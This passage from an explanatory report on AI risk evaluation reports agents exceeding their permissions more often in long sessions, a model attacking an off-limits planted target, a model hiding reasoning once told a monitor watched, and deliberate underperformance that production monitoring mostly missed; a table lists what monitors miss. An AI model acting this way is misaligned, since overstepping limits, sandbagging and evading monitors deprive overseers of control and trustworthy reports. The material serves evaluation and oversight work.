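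Another test found a problem that a developer testing only short sessions would have missed. Each agent did a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a final one. Its permissions changed during this work, and the user did not always mention the changes. Agents went moderately beyond their permissions in 8.6% of cases with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. None of the violations was severe. If each extra task carried the same independent risk, doubling their number would raise 8.6% to about 16%, so most of the increase could come from working longer.

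The Hugging Face attack also led to a new test, in which OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and placed an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding software. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services and doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit.

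Flaws in old tests are harder to act on because someone has to look for them. Anthropic found its three breaches only by reviewing its past runs. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because of a set-up mistake, and recorded the change in a public log. A log like this lets customers who relied on the first version see what has changed, though this correction had little to do with dangerous channels.

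### What monitoring can and cannot detect

The developer chose to monitor two channels and will probably watch for signs of harm through the others too. How much it can detect depends on the kind of channel.

| Kind of channel | What monitoring can detect | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Destructive or unusual actions | Mistakes that look like ordinary work, such as a travel date in a polite email |
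| Indirect prompt injection | Known attacks, and private data going to an unfamiliar address | A false payment request to an approved colleague |
| Indirect access | Suspicious account histories, and accounts that behave alike | Work on downloaded weights or with other companies' models |
| Downstream integration | Odd patterns in requests to the model, if the cloud company shares its logs | What the builder's software does with the answers |

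OpenAI's tests of its own monitors illustrate the first row. When staff told Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When they also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, it wrote down less of its reasoning and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack. But when staff told Astra to do badly at programming tasks deliberately and hide it, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring flagged only 2.1% of cases. Deliberate failure looks much like an ordinary mistake, so monitoring is a poor treatment for any harm that resembles one.

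For indirect access, OpenAI says it has given its monitoring systems more context for high-risk users, to catch abuse that draws on several conversations. The added context can't help once the user moves to another company's model.

Builders may see even less than the developer does. The AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing during long simulated hacking tasks. If the same happens in ordinary use, a company that monitors its agent by reading those summaries will have large gaps in its records.

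With a fake helpline, the first warning may come from a victim. Suppose each victim has a 2% chance of making a complaint that reaches the developer. The chance of at least one complaint after *n* victims is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes 50% only after about 35 people have lost money. A lack of complaints in the first month is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Staff can learn more by planting dummy cases, as the cloud company did with the five helplines, and recording how many the monitor finds and how quickly.

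### Questions for a reviewer

A buyer, regulator or board member can learn a lot about an evaluation's scope by asking a few questions, even if they lack the skills to repeat the tests.

| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| What exactly did you test? | The name of the model, with no list of tools, permissions and safeguards |
| Which channels did you consider but not test? | "None", or a list on which every item has a test |
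| Why does this test also cover that channel? | "It's the same model" |
| How many runs and attempts produced this result? | A percentage with no numbers behind it |
| What access and how much time did the outside testers have? | The name of a respected organisation and nothing else |
| Who accepted the remaining risk, and what is the total? | A committee, or separate risks that nobody has added up |
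| How do you know the monitoring works? | "We haven't had any alerts" |
| What would make you withdraw this statement? | "We review it regularly" |
| What has changed since you signed it? | Nobody has checked |

A bad answer doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. The developer may have done good work and described it badly, so the reviewer should ask for the records before drawing a conclusion. If there are no records, the reviewer should treat the channel as untested.
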